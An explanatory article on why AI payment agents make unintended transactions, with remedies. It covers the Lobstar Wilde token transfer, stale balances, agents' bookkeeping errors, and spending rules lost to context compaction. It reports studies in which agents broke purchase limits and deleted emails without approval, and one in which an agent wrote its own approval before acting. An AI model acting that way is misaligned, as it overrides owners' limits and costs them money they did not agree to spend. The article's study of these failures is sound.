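# How autonomous agents that handle payments fail: lost context, tool-interface errors and their prevention

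## What a payment agent is and where it keeps its knowledge of money

A payment agent is an AI program that can spend money without a person approving each payment. It runs a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a loop. The model produces a step, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces the next step. Many AI agents work this way, but a payment agent can also take steps that send funds or sign transactions. Developers have connected such agents to payment cards, trading accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, which the agents use to buy data, trade tokens and pay people for errands.

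Some of the resulting payments are unwanted. Fraud causes some of these, but an agent can also send the wrong amount or pay the same bill twice with no attacker involved. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash traced one such transfer, by an agent named Lobstar Wilde, to a fact about the wallet that had been lost from the agent's working record. In other cases the agent has all the facts, but an amount changes meaning between the model and the payment system. Both problems are easier to understand after an example of a payment that goes right.

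### One ordinary payment

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave twelve models a wallet and asked each for the combined market value of two companies. The answer requires a share price and a share count for each company. Every model bought the same four items (two price quotes and two sheets of data from company filings) for a total of $0.030. The sellers were simulated, but the payments were real. The models paid in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar, on the Solana blockchain, a public payment database that many independent computers maintain together.

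Each purchase begins with the client's request, which contains the question, a spending limit and an instruction to account for expenses. The harness, which is the software around the model, stores messages, runs tools and returns their results. It receives the request and places it in the context, which is all the text the model can use to produce its next step.

The model's output is also text. To buy something, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. A call for a price quote might name a tool for paid web requests, then give the seller's web address and the most the tool may pay. Writing the call doesn't move any money, and the model cannot move any by itself.

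The harness runs the tool, which contacts the seller's server. The tool and server then follow x402, an open standard for paying for individual web requests. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency company that contributed the standard, describes the steps in its documentation, *How it works*. The server replies with the price, the recipient and the forms of payment it accepts. The tool signs a payment with the wallet's key and repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks signed payments and submits them to the ledger. Once the facilitator has verified the payment, the server prepares the data. The facilitator then settles the payment, and the server sends the data with a confirmation.

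The harness adds both to the context, so the model has a share price to calculate with and some text about what the quote cost. If the model later finds that it bought the wrong quote, it can correct its answer, but as Chen and colleagues point out, this does not reverse the transfer.

More cautious systems add stages between the tool call and the signature. *ChainClaw* (2026), a framework for agents that act on public ledgers, first simulates the transaction and returns control to the model if the simulation fails. It then displays a preview of the exact payment before anything signs it, and tracks the transaction after submission.

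The amount of a payment starts in the client's words, then becomes part of the model's text, an argument in a tool call and finally a number on the ledger. The ledger number is always whole because payment systems count in an indivisible smallest unit, such as the cent for dollars, the lamport for Solana's own currency and the wei for Ethereum's. A currency's decimals give the number of places between the displayed amount and that unit. In an example from *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026), a ledger balance of 54,331,159 is $54.33 because USDC has six decimals.

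### How many such payments there are

x402 is named after 402 "Payment Required", a status code in the web's technical standards that had gone unused. Coinbase has since handed the protocol to the x402 Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched it in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. Several of these companies have their own agent payment protocols, but *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that x402 has far more deployed traffic than those protocols.

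Part of its appeal lies in very small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the payment company Stripe's standard American rate for online card payments, 2.9% plus $0.30. The $0.30 fixed fee is ten times the combined cost of the four items in the market-value task.

Jin and colleagues also counted x402 payments on Base, a public ledger that carries much of this traffic. They took transactions from the published addresses of known facilitators, decoded the payer, recipient and amount, and kept only payments that matched a USDC transfer on the ledger in all three. In the 30 days to early August 2026, they found 11,641,544 settlements worth about $639,049, a mean of $0.055 each. There were 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, so the average buyer made about 689 payments.

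These figures do not show how many of the buyers were autonomous agents, because a ledger records which key signed a payment, not whether a person, an ordinary script or a language model used it. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base over an earlier 280-day period ending in June 2026. In 21.20% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop, and the paper classes these as fictitious. Another 63.78% moved between addresses with linked funding, such as a group of wallets that one operator had filled and the account that they paid. Some of these may reflect real customers of a platform that holds wallets on their behalf, but the ledger data cannot confirm this. Only 15.02% reached a recipient outside any identifiable cluster.

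Those shares may differ in the later month that Jin and colleagues measured, but they are reason enough to treat 11.64 million as a count of payments through one protocol. The total number of agent payments could also be higher, since this count omits every agent that pays by card, trades on an exchange or sends tokens directly.

### Custody, and whether a payment can come back

An agent has custody, the power to move funds, when its tool calls can produce a valid payment. On a public ledger, custody depends on a private key, a secret number used to generate signatures. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, likens the key to a bearer asset because whoever holds it controls the money, whereas a company can withdraw an ordinary access permission.

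The model doesn't need to have the key in its context. The wallet service that Yin describes keeps the secret from which all keys derive in encrypted storage, and agents that run on a schedule while the user is away hold no keys. They send requests under a credential of limited scope, and the service does the signing. Such an agent still has custody, because its requests move money. People have the fewest chances to catch a mistake before the money is sent when an agent runs unattended like this, because nobody is present to confirm the payment.

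Outside ledgers, the credential is usually a card number or access to an account. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) mentions more limited credentials, such as single-use virtual cards and payment mandates with a maximum amount. An agent that holds only one of these can lose no more than its limit. Many agents that deal with money have no custody of it. The systems in Algithami's survey range from agents that only read a ledger, through agents that prepare a transaction without signing it, to agents that sign on their own.

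What a mistake costs depends heavily on the payment system. After a card payment, the payer can ask the merchant for a refund or dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. Banks can sometimes recall a transfer too. None of these methods is certain to work.

A ledger transfer has no such intermediary. Yin notes that once the network has finalised the block containing the transfer, only a reorganisation of the ledger itself can reverse it. The payer can only ask the recipient to return the money. Finality takes a little time, and until then a transaction can be visible to everyone and still drop out. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a specification that lets a seller deliver at that early stage and recommends but does not require waiting for confirmation. The delay puts a seller who delivers too soon at risk, but it does not give the payer a dependable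 way to cancel.

### The four places where facts about money sit

Facts about the money any payment agent handles are held in four places: the payment system's own record, the model's context, files that persist after a session ends, and the mind of the person whose money it is. When an agent makes a payment that nobody intended and no attacker is involved, the facts in two of these places conflict.

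The payment system's record is the ledger, or the account history at a bank or card company. It determines the balance, and every payment changes it, including payments by other people into or out of the same account. The other three places hold copies of parts of that record or intended changes to it, and none of them updates automatically when the record changes.

The context holds whatever earlier steps put there, such as a balance the agent looked up, a receipt, or a remark from the user that some purchase can wait. If a $40 charge from elsewhere reaches the account after the agent looks up a balance of $90, the context still contains $90 until the agent looks again. Yin observed the same effect in an agent that had wrongly concluded that the user had no account at a certain exchange and kept repeating this after the cause of the error was gone.

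Context is also short-lived. It belongs to a session, which is one continuous conversation record, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the harness performs compaction, which replaces the older messages with a summary and leaves the recent ones unchanged. A summary that reads "bought several data sets" omits their prices and sellers. A session reset starts a new session with none of the old conversation record.

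Only files carry over from one session to the next. In OpenClaw, the harness that pashpashpash used, these are text documents on disk that contain the agent's instructions, its notes and a description of its character. OpenClaw inserts them into the context at the start of every session, and the agent can also search its notes by meaning through an index. Before compaction, OpenClaw prompts the model to write anything important to disk, though a crash can end a session before that happens. Balances and past tool calls exist only in the conversation unless they have been written down, and a reset removes them. The agent then starts up without those figures, but its personality and list of tools are intact, so little appears to be missing from the outside.

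A ledger the harness keeps is also a file of this kind, and it is more reliable than notes a model writes when prompted. In the design in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the software records an identifier, a payee and a spending limit before it requests a card with that limit from the payment provider. The provider keeps its own list of cards and their charges. The two records can differ even when everything works. If a merchant charges $24 to a card with a $30 limit, the software's ledger shows $30 set aside and the provider's shows $24 spent.

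The last place is the user's head, which holds the purpose of the payment, the budget, and a good deal that the user never thought to type. Yin gives the example of a request to "move my stables somewhere safer", where "stables" are stablecoins, tokens such as USDC that track the value of a currency. The user may own several of them on several ledgers, and "safer" could refer to the ledger, the company that holds the coins or the route between them. Many transactions could fit this request, so the agent should ask the user what they mean. Yin argues that even when a request is clearer, no layer of software can decide whether a transaction matches what a person meant. A preview makes that comparison easy for a person who is there to see it.

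An agent can overspend when its notes leave out purchases that appear in the payment record. Suppose a user lets an agent spend $100 a month from a card with $500 on it, and the agent spends $70 in the first week. When a new session begins, the notes file lists the $100 budget but not the purchases, so the agent orders something for $80. The card company approves the charge because the card still has $430 available, and the month's spending reaches $150.

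This can happen even when memory works correctly. If a tool expects cents and the model supplies dollars, an $80 payment goes out as 80 cents, while the context still shows $80.

### What counts as an unintended transaction

An unintended transaction is a payment that differs from what the person asked for or what the agent said it would do. The definition includes the agent's stated plan because an agent running unattended often chooses its own purchases, with no instruction that names an amount. If it says it will send $300 and sends $3,000, the payment is unintended even though no user specified an amount.

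A valid signature does not protect against unintended transfers. A ledger checks that the right key signed and that the funds exist, and Yin remarks that a hundred unintended transfers signed with the correct key would pass both checks.

A transaction can also lose money and still be intended. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) followed four trading agents, each with its own strategy, for six and a half months. The best gained 0.836% per trade on average and the worst lost 0.043%. Where the losing agent followed its strategy, its trades were bad investments, but they were intended. If it had bought ten times the planned quantity by mistake, the purchase would have been unintended even if the price had then doubled.

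In a theft, someone else causes the payment, either by taking the key or by giving the agent false instructions. The line between theft and the agent's own failure is not always clear. Some simulated sellers in *Agent Money Benchmark* ask the agent to pay again for data it has already bought. The request is dishonest, but the agent could refuse it by checking its own receipts, and an honest seller's billing error would test the agent in the same way.

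If the tool or the payment system rejects a payment because there isn't enough money or an argument has the wrong form, no money moves. The harness returns an error message to the context, where the model can act on it. In a silent error, the tool accepts a wrong amount or recipient, the payment goes through, and the harness returns a confirmation instead of an error message.

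## Losing track of balances and past payments

To work out how much money has just arrived in an account, an agent needs to know the previous balance. In February 2026 the agent Lobstar Wilde bought about $300 worth of a token as a gift for a stranger, then sent him its entire holding of roughly 52.4 million tokens. Published valuations of the gift range from $250,000 to $450,000. The ledger accepted the transfer without returning an error message.

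Lobstar Wilde lacked a fact about its own wallet. Other agents have relied on outdated balances or recorded payments that nobody had made.

### How Lobstar Wilde lost the balance

The agent's developer is Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who writes as pashpashpash. He gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on the social network X and tools for trading tokens. Strangers then created a memecoin, a token whose appeal rests mainly on a joke, and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. They sent 5% of the tokens to the agent's wallet and set up the wallet to collect trading fees.

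When somebody begged for money in its replies on X, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR tokens, sent them to that person and reposted the plea with a mocking comment.

One morning Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. The stored conversation contained a tool call with a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit. The harness sends the conversation with every request, so the provider rejected each request before the model received it. Pash does not know how the long name got there. He was running an older version of OpenClaw, and he understands that a later version fixed the problem.

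He tried to compact the conversation by hand and got the same error. Compaction uses the model to write the summary, and the provider was rejecting every request to the model. OpenClaw also never issued its usual prompt to save important facts to disk, because it does so only when a conversation nears the context limit.

That left a session reset, which kept the agent's files but removed its earlier balance lookups. The agent had learned of its 5% allocation from those lookups and had never written it down. Pash thinks the allocation didn't seem worth writing down because it was just a fact the agent had come across while using the wallet.

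Pash told the agent to read its earlier conversations. It found its purchases, gifts and taunts, and within minutes was behaving as it had before the crash, but it did not recover the state of the wallet. The retrospective describes the agent both as going through messages on Telegram, where Pash chatted with it, and as opening the stored transcripts of the old session. The Telegram messages may not have contained any balances. The transcripts should have included the results of earlier lookups, so if the agent opened them, it had access to the information but failed to carry it into the new context.

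Soon afterwards an X user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had tetanus and needed 4 SOL for treatment. SOL is Solana's own currency, and 4 SOL was worth about $320. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, looked up its balance and sent all 52 million tokens. According to Pash, the agent mistook its whole balance for the tokens it had just bought.

### The missing subtraction

The size of a purchase is the difference between two balances:

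purchase = balance after − balance before

The agent treated its balance after the trade as the amount it had bought. This is correct only if the wallet was empty before the trade.

Pash doesn't report how many tokens the $300 bought, but two valuations of the gift give a range. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog valued the 52.439 million tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them. At that price, $300 buys about 63,000 tokens, so the purchase would have raised the balance from about 52,376,000 to 52,439,000. The agent should have sent only the newly bought tokens, but it sent more than 800 times as many. At Pash's valuation of $450,000, $300 would have bought only about 35,000 tokens, and the gift would have been about 1,500 times too large.

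On either valuation, the purchase changed the balance by around 0.1%. Nobody could have worked out its size from the second balance alone.

The agent could have caught the mistake without remembering the old session. The earlier balance was on the ledger, and a lookup before the trade would have returned it. The price was also a clue. If $300 had bought 5% of all LOBSTAR tokens, the entire supply would have been worth $6,000, whereas ForkLog's valuation implies about $5 million.

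### What the gift was worth

The published valuations differ partly because the price of LOBSTAR rose after the news spread. ForkLog gives about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 at publication. The agent's own post, soon after the mistake, also mentions a quarter of a million dollars. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer, which is hard to reconcile with ForkLog's $250,000. SolanaFloor's figure probably uses a later price.

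All of these are paper values, meaning the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and, according to SolanaFloor, received around $40,000. A large sale of a thinly traded token pushes the price down as it goes through, so the last tokens sell for far less than the first.

LOBSTAR traded against a pool, a shared reserve of two currencies that people swap between, worth about $300,000 according to CryptoRank. Such pools normally hold equal values of both currencies, which would leave about $150,000 to pay people selling LOBSTAR. In that case, no one could have sold the agent's holding there for $250,000 without new buyers arriving.

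The $40,000 is therefore a better estimate of what the agent gave away than any of the paper values, although a slower sale might have raised more. It is still 125 times the $320 the stranger had asked for. Pash had received most of the tokens as a gift, and the attention brought in so many trading fees that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Someone whose agent makes the same mistake with dollars is unlikely to have either piece of luck.

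### The decimal-point theory

ForkLog reported a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw reply from a trading service and sent 52.439 million.

The theory can be checked against the price. If 52,439 tokens were worth 4 SOL, a thousand times as many were worth 4,000 SOL, or about $320,000. That is between ForkLog's $250,000 and Pash's $450,000. It fits the theory, given how fast the price was moving, but the range is wide enough that many other theories would fit too.

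A misplaced decimal point explains less well why the agent sent its entire balance. If the agent had calculated a gift of 52,439 tokens and then moved the decimal point three places, the result would have matched the wallet's total only by coincidence.

The coincidence disappears if the agent misread the balance. In that version, it buys $300 worth of tokens, looks up its balance and reads it as 52,439. That is close to what $300 would buy, so the agent assumes this is the amount it just bought and sends the whole balance. The misreading would explain why the number looked reasonable, but the agent would also have had to lose track of its earlier holding, because an agent that remembered owning 5% of the supply would not expect its total balance to equal its latest purchase.

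Pash's explanation has first-hand support. He had access to the system, quotes the error message that stopped it, and describes which files survived the reset. Branch worked from public information. Pash's evidence is weaker on the last step, because he infers how the agent interpreted the balance from what it did next. His retrospective does not include the result of the token purchase or the arguments of the transfer, which could show whether a number changed between the purchase and the transfer.

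Other explanations have less evidence behind them. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misinterpreted request for a donation. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and nothing in Pash's account suggests that the agent misunderstood the request. CryptoRank reports that the agent itself attributed the mistake to its poor arithmetic. The agent also posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", although the request was for 4 SOL and it had just spent about $300. A model's later description of its own mistake is also generated text, and here it conflicts with the purchase.

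Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the wallet did profit from the attention, but neither SolanaFloor nor CryptoRank offers evidence that anyone planned the transfer. The best-supported explanation is still that the agent lost track of its balance.

### Balances that have gone out of date

An agent can also get a balance wrong because the figure in its context is out of date. Yin, who recorded failures while building a wallet service, found outdated balances both in the model's context and in the data that the tools returned.

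The problem came from an old conclusion in the agent's context that a user had no account at an exchange. Yin attributes the error to the agent giving too much weight to an earlier observation. Here the error blocked payments, but it could also make an agent rely on money that is already gone. Yin's remedy is a rule that whenever a user repeats a request that would move money, the agent must look up the current state before consulting the earlier conversation.

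A fresh lookup can still return an old balance. Many wallet tools get their data from an indexer, a service that copies a ledger into a database for easier searching. The copy lags behind the ledger, so an indexer may still show money as available shortly after it has been spent. Yin's service therefore queries a computer on the payment network directly and compares results from several providers.

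The payment happens after the balance lookup, so the wallet may no longer have enough money to cover it. In Yin's notation, a payment τ is a function defined only on dom(τ), the set of wallet states with enough money to cover the payment. The wallet must be in dom(τ) when the payment goes out, but a balance looked up during planning shows only that it was in dom(τ) earlier.

A ledger rejects a payment that the wallet cannot cover, so an outdated balance is more dangerous when the agent uses it to calculate how much to send. Suppose a user asks an agent to keep $1,000 in an account and move anything above that into savings. The agent looks up a balance of $1,400 and prepares a transfer of $400. Before the transfer goes out, a $300 bill reduces the balance to $1,100. The account can still cover the transfer, so it succeeds and leaves only $700.

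Yin's service reads the balance again just before signing and refuses any payment that the wallet cannot cover. It doesn't reduce the amount, because that would produce a payment the user never saw. The refusal includes the token, the current balance and the shortfall. This also helps with the second most common failure in Yin's records, in which the agent picks an empty wallet when the user has money in another one.

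The check would not have helped in the savings example, because $1,100 covers a $400 transfer. The software would have had to recalculate the amount from the new balance.

Yin's records do not show how common these failures are. They cover 108 operations on one operator's wallets, and the underlying data is not public. Yin confirmed at least one incident of each kind but suspects that the records miss some cases of indexer lag because early ones cleared up before anyone investigated.

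Notes on disk go out of date as well. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep notes in text files. In one example, an agent had a file for each of three people, all marked as the user's neighbours. Two lived in Bali and one in Montreal. When the user moved from Bali to Montreal, the agent updated the user's address but not the other files, and then counted all three people as current neighbours.

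Some questions in this part of the test involve debts. For example, a user owes a neighbour money, moves to another city, and asks whether they owe the new neighbour anything. A payment agent with the notes above could pay the wrong person. When the researchers told the agent to list neighbours by city in a single file, changing one address was enough to keep the notes correct.

With this note-taking system but without such instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 84% of the longest questions about changing facts, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 79% and GPT-5.5 answered 57%.

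### Payments that the accounts omit or invent

The same models did far worse when they had to keep accounts. Shutova and colleagues gave agents long conversations in which a group of people mentioned who had paid for what. Unrelated messages made up 10% to 50% of each conversation. The agent had to work out who should pay whom once debts in opposite directions had cancelled out.

The researchers examined the notes of one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to see how the errors arose. The main problem was inaccurate records rather than arithmetic. The agent recorded most messages correctly but occasionally skipped a payment, entered one twice under different descriptions, or made one up. One €18 round of drinks appeared both as "drinks" and as "beers at the pub". Another entry had Alice paying €15 for a sandwich, although no message in the dataset mentioned a sandwich.

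The agent also merged two payments into one. Alice had reported spending €45 on museum tickets for everyone, and more than forty messages later Bob reported spending €48 on museum entry for three. The notes showed a single payment of €48 by Alice.

If both bills covered the same three people, they came to €93, or €31 each. Alice should get back €14 and Bob €17, and the third person should pay €31. The agent's notes give a total of €48, or €16 each. An agent that settled up from these notes would give Alice €32 and charge Bob and the third person €16 each, even though Bob is owed €17.

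Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the fifteen longest accounting tasks, getting 16% of its settlements right. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 7% right, and Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got none. Five memory and search systems, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored zero.

The researchers then gave some agents written instructions on how a person would organise the accounts. The instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but DeepSeek V4 Flash still got nothing right. Such instructions can improve the layout of the accounts, but they cannot help much if the entries are wrong.

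Shorter tasks show how the errors add up. The researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro on fifteen conversations at each of three lengths. In one setup, the agent took notes as it went. In another, it took no notes, and a search tool gave it the twenty original messages that best matched the question. The figures are the share of settlements it got right.

| Method | 10 transactions | 20 transactions | 50 transactions |
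|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | 73% | 67% | 20% |
| Twenty original messages | 100% | 73% | 0% |

A simple calculation comes close to the first row. If the agent has a 97% chance of recording each transaction correctly, and one error spoils the settlement, the chance of a correct settlement after *n* transactions is 0.97 to the power *n*, which is 74% for ten transactions, 54% for twenty and 22% for fifty. With only fifteen conversations at each length, the fit may be partly luck, but it supports the researchers' view that an error rate tolerable in a short task becomes a serious problem in a long one. An owner who spot-checked a few entries would probably find no errors.

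The results in the second row are a reason to go back to original records. With ten transactions, the search tool could supply all the relevant messages, and the agent made no mistakes. With fifty, the tool's twenty messages could not cover them all, and the agent got every settlement wrong. It did better with notes at fifty transactions, but still got four out of five settlements wrong.

The researchers deleted the conversation after every message, so the agent worked only from its instructions, the new message and whatever files it opened. A full context window therefore cannot explain the errors in the notes. Even with the full conversation available, a model the researchers used to prepare the correct answers sometimes invented transactions, so they gave it calculation tools and checked its results by hand.

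An overlong tool name, not a lack of context space, ended Lobstar Wilde's session. A larger context can delay compaction and may make some errors rarer, but it would not have prevented this crash.

### Reading balances and keeping a ledger

The direct remedy is to read the balance from the payment system before and after each step and have software calculate the difference. Pash lists this check among the habits that protect agent builders. In Lobstar Wilde's case, the two readings would have shown a purchase of about 63,000 tokens, based on ForkLog's price, regardless of what the agent remembered.

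The harness should also keep a ledger of payments outside the model. When a payment goes through, the software copies its amount, recipient and transaction number from the payment system's reply. The model doesn't summarise the payments, so it can't turn one into two, and the software can recognise a transaction number that arrives twice. Code can add up the entries, so a new session can start with the correct totals even if the old conversation is gone.

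This solves an easier problem than the one Shutova and colleagues posed. Their agents had to find payments in ordinary conversation, where "drinks" and "beers at the pub" may or may not be the same expense. An agent's own payments come with exact amounts and identifiers, but some of this ambiguity remains if the agent also has to track cash that people mention in messages.

An agent can check its ledger and the account balance against each other. If a card account starts with $500 and the ledger shows one payment of $70, the balance should be $430. If the card company reports $390, another $40 has left the account, perhaps because the owner bought something or another program used the card. The agent cannot tell from the balance what the $40 was for, but it can stop and ask before it spends more.

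Little direct evidence shows how much a balance check improves an agent's behaviour. Yin switched off the payment tool's check for sufficient funds in a test of 60 requests designed to provoke failures. On the three models with complete results, the share of acceptable responses changed by less than four percentage points. For Claude, it rose from 81.7% to 83.3%. Yin points out that the agent could still read balances through another tool, and that the scoring accepted any cautious refusal. With only 60 requests, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

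A check for sufficient funds would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, because the wallet held 52.4 million tokens and the agent asked to send 52.4 million. A limit on the value of each payment could have blocked it.

Subtracting balances can give the wrong amount if other money arrives between the two readings. Suppose a wallet holds 1,000 tokens and the agent buys 200 more. If a stranger sends it 5,000 before the second reading, the balance rises to 6,200 and the difference is 5,200. An agent that treats this as its purchase will give away the stranger's tokens too. This could easily happen to a wallet as public as Lobstar Wilde's. The trade record shows how many tokens the trade delivered, so the software should compare that number with the difference and stop if they don't match.

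Fees can also cause a mismatch. If an agent sends 10 SOL and pays a fee in SOL, its balance falls by slightly more than 10. The software has to account for the fee separately, or it will report an error after every correct payment.

Some mistakes leave the balance and the payment records consistent with each other. A balance does not show that the owner needs $900 of it for rent tomorrow, and a list of past payments does not contain the rules for future ones unless somebody adds them. If a tool reads every amount in the wrong unit, both balance readings will be wrong in the same way. In an example from Yin, an agent asked to send one unit sends ten. The balance falls by ten and the ledger records a payment of ten, so the two agree despite the error.

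## Losing the rules on spending

Owners often give an agent a spending rule, such as a limit on each purchase or an instruction to ask first, as a message in the conversation. Compaction can remove that message along with the rest of the older text. The agent can then make a payment that its owner has forbidden, even if its record of the balance is exact.

A lost spending rule is harder to notice and recover than a lost fact, such as an account balance. An agent that needs a balance for a calculation may notice that it is missing, and can look it up. But the agent can plan and complete a payment without noticing that a rule is missing, and it can't look the rule up in a payment system because no such system has a record of what the owner wrote in a chat.

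Most of the evidence on lost rules comes from agents that handle email, documents and code. Only one of the experiments below included purchases.

### A limit that disappears from a summary

Suppose a café owner gives an agent a card account with $3,000 in it and writes, "Keep us stocked. Never pay over $200 without asking me." The agent buys cups for $85 and filters for $60. A part for the coffee machine costs $240, so the agent asks, and the owner agrees. The account now holds $2,615.

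By Friday the conversation has become too long, and the harness compacts it into this summary:

> Task: keep the café stocked. Bought cups ($85), filters ($60) and a machine part ($240). Balance $2,615. Next: reorder coffee beans when stock falls below 5 kg.

On Saturday the beans run low, and a new order comes to $380. The agent looks up the balance, finds enough money and pays.

Everything in the summary is true. The balance matches the card company's record and the payments add up, so it passes the checks that catch a lost balance. The summary may even make the mistake more likely, because it lists the $240 purchase but not the owner's approval, which makes payments above $200 look routine.

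### What happens after one compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. In each test, an agent received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless tasks, and then got a request it could fulfill only by breaking the rule. One of the nine rules barred purchases above $100. Others barred emailing people outside the company or deleting a live database. Software checked the agent's final tool call for a violation without executing the call.

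Seven models attempted each of the nine tasks three times under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total. With the rule in view, no model broke it in any of 189 episodes. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of another 189 episodes. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

In another condition, the agents never received a rule, and they took the forbidden action 47% of the time. An agent that loses a rule therefore doesn't always break it, because often it would not have taken the action anyway.

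Violations of the purchase limit rose by 43 percentage points. Each task had 21 episodes per condition, so nine purchases exceeded the limit after compaction and none did before. This is direct evidence about spending, but the sample is very small.

Chen also examined whether agents broke the rule because it was missing from their summaries. Another model read the summaries from five of the seven models and judged whether each still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but did so in 38% of the 315 where it was lost. Two thirds of these episodes came from conditions in which an adversary tried to get the rule removed. When three other models judged 81 compaction episodes by majority vote, the violation rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

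In those comparisons, the summaries without the rule may also have been worse in other ways. A smaller test on GLM-5.1 addresses this. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when it was removed from the summary, and never when it was put back into the same summary.

GLM-5.1 got its perfect score because of the summaries it wrote. When it continued from a summary written by DeepSeek, it broke the rule 53% of the time. An owner who picks a reliable model to make payments could still see it break spending rules if the harness uses a different model to write the summaries.

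Chen deliberately used a tight word limit for the summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. Agents may do better than the headline figure if their summaries are longer, or worse if they run for weeks.

### Constraint pinning

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning, in which the harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction cannot change. After every compaction, the harness inserts the rules word for word beside the new summary and checks that the context still contains them. In the café example, the agent would have had "Never pay over $200 without asking me" in its context on Saturday, next to the list of purchases.

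With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after compaction. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens (words or parts of words), while conversations typically run to 10,000 tokens or more before a harness compacts them.

A repeated rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested permitted actions, including a purchase below the limit. Agents completed 99% of these actions when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the ordinary conversation.

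Putting the rule in the system message had the same protective effect. The system message is standing text from the developer, and many harnesses do not compact it. In a test with three models, compaction increased violations of rules in a user's message by 50 percentage points but did not increase violations of rules in the system message. Users of a finished product often cannot edit the system message, so pinning is still useful for rules given in the conversation.

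Pinning requires an explicit rule. If the café owner has turned down three expensive suppliers without explaining why, the harness has no sentence to copy. If the owner later changes a rule, such as by raising the limit to $500, the harness has to replace the pinned text. A model cannot reliably tell whether the owner wrote a message in its context, so Chen recommends a separate channel for such changes.

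### When the agent can see the rule and breaks it

Pinning works only if agents obey the rules in their context. They did in Chen's tests, but an experiment with a longer task had a worse result.

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent began deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". They used scripted replies such as "Keep going" to keep the agent working without ever approving a deletion. The inbox was long enough to trigger compaction partway through.

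Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

These sessions were not fully independent. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, so a single bad summary could affect five sessions.

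The summaries used in 25 sessions kept the instruction, and those used in the other 75 omitted it. Agents made unapproved deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). The first rate is close to the 38% in Chen's tests. Two failures are few, but together with the 13 failures after a reminder, they show that an agent can still break a rule it has in view.

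In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. A payment agent that made the second mistake would ask for permission to pay $380 and send the money in the same step.

Two differences could explain why a visible rule worked better in Chen's tests. There, the agent had to respond to one request with one tool call, whereas the email agent kept working for many steps. "Don't act until I tell you to" also requires the agent to judge whether permission has arrived. If a summary describes the job as deleting promotional emails, the agent can mistake "Keep going" for permission. It could make the same mistake with "Ask me before paying over $200."

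Wang and colleagues then built CONPACT, a larger test of whether instructions survive compaction. They placed 15 standing instructions in long records of chats, tool use and online research, usually about 100,000 tokens each. None concerned money, but one told the agent to show the user any message or change and wait for approval. Different models and methods compacted the records, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each instruction was still present.

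On average, 17% of the instructions survived. In tests on longer records, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of instructions from research sessions but only 6.7% from chats, using the same summarising prompt. In records of tool use, one method kept 36% of instructions from the start of the conversation and 80% of those from the end. That pattern is bad for spending rules, which owners are likely to give at the start, when they set up the agent.

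The researchers also checked whether a model followed the instructions. For six of the instructions, the model was free to write a reply or call a tool, and a judge decided whether it had complied. The figures exclude responses the judge could not classify.

| What the model had in its context | Responses that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| Full record, with no instruction | 27.8% |
| Summary of a record that had contained the instruction | 31.8% |
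| Full record, with the instruction near the start | 73.4% |
| Summary, with the instruction added after it | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model did little better than if it had never received the instruction. Keeping the whole conversation is not enough either, because the model often failed to follow an instruction that was 100,000 tokens back (third row).

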